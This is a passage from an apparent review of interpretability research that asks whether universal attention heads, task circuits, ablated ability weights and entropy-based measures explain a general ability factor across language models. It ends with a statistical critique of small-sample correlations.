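It is tempting to treat these heads as the source of the general factor, but a factor describes differences between models. Suppose the score on task i depends on the quality u of some universal component, with weight aᵢ. Across models, the component adds

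aᵢaⱼ Var(u)

to the covariance of the scores on tasks i and j. If the component works equally well in every model, Var(u) is zero and it adds nothing, however badly the models would do without it. Similarly, every program on a computer needs the power supply, but the power supply does not explain why some computers are faster than others.

The type of failure also counts against a simple link between the universal head and a general factor. With head 29 disabled, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and on MBPP it wrote a function for testing prime numbers regardless of the question. This looks more like a breakdown in producing text than a lower level of ability. In Qwen2.5 7B, the universal head mattered greatly for mathematics and programming but little for the general score, whereas a general factor loads on nearly all benchmarks.

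Universal heads could still contribute to the general factor if they work better in some models than in others. To show this, researchers would have to measure how well the heads work in many models and test whether this predicts the models' scores on the factor. A general factor does not require any component that all tasks use, as Thomson showed with dice.

### How much overlap depends on the units

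Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached a different conclusion about specialised components. They studied circuits, the sets of components a model needs for a task, in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They built one version of the circuits from attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and another from individual neurons within the perceptrons.

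When circuits were built from attention heads and perceptrons, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. The difference was 29.4 points when circuits were built from neurons, but these circuits varied widely between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

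Bair and colleagues' results can also be right, because they searched only among attention heads and set the universal ones aside. Li and Subramani's larger circuits included many perceptrons, which probably do work common to every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six tasks' circuits. Of these, 14 were perceptrons and three were attention heads. One of the three heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token, as one of Bair and colleagues' universal heads did in another Llama model.

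Any comparison with benchmark scores would depend on which model components researchers use to measure task similarity. If they used shared heads and perceptrons, nearly all tasks would look related, much as they do when a general factor dominates the scores. Shared neurons in the same models would make nearly all tasks look unrelated, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

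The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits that two different methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks.

Shared components can still predict performance in narrower cases. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses them to predict whether a model that can do arithmetic in one number format can also do it in another. The paper covers only one ability, so it does not test whether different abilities form separate groups.

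### A profile for each benchmark

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, produced something that resembles a table of loadings from inside a model. They chose ten abilities based on theories of human intelligence, such as deductive reasoning and spatial reasoning, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They used these questions to find the weights that mattered most for each ability, and set the top 1.024% of the weights in the multilayer perceptrons to zero. They then measured

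impact = (original score − score after removal) / (original score − score from guessing)

If accuracy on a four-choice benchmark falls from 80% to 60%, the impact is 20/55, or about 0.36.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, performance on each of the ten benchmarks depended on several abilities. GSM8K performance depended most on the weights for factual knowledge and for relationships between things described in a text, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning. This could mean that word problems mainly test reading, or that the method did not isolate the abilities well. All the questions used to find the weights were multiple-choice, so the weights may also handle that format.

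Benchmarks with similar impact profiles should depend on similar weights, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether models' scores on those benchmarks also rise and fall together. They also fixed the ten abilities in advance, whereas Maimon and colleagues derived their eight skills from the scores. The profiles therefore cannot show that the factors found in scores exist inside a model.

### One measure per model

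Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, correlated internal measures directly with benchmark scores. They used eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. One internal measure was the model's lowest average uncertainty about the next token, which they call the entropy floor. The other two describe how widely the hidden states vary across different directions. One of these is the effective rank,

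ER = (1/K) exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i and K is the number of directions. With four directions that each have 25% of the variance, it is 1. If one direction has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.30.

All nine correlations between the internal measures and the benchmarks were negative, ranging from about −0.32 to −0.75. Models with higher scores tended to be more certain and to have more compact hidden states. Only the correlation between the entropy floor and BIG-Bench Hard was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it would not be significant after a simple correction for testing nine correlations, which requires p below 0.05/9, or about 0.006.

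Eight models are too few to establish much. With that sample, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant, even without correction for multiple comparisons. The 95% confidence interval around −0.75 runs from about −0.95 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. A study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. These eight are not independent, since five are Qwen models and two are Llama models.

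Model size could also explain the correlation between the entropy floor and benchmark scores. The entropy floor correlated at −0.85 with the logarithm of the number of weights. If scores on BIG-Bench Hard correlated at 0.9 with that logarithm, size alone could produce a correlation of about −0.77 between entropy and scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation with entropy weakened from −0.80 to −0.29 when Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for size.

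The correlations were stronger on two tests that Chakraborty and colleagues designed to match their measures. On one of them, which used ambiguous sentences, accuracy had a correlation of −0.79 with the entropy floor. But that test had only 20 distinct items, and the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 when they changed the lengths of text used to measure entropy.

A larger sample would make these correlations more precise, but each measure would still give only one number per model. Such a number might track a general factor, but showing whether arithmetic is closer to algebra than to translation requires a measure for each task.
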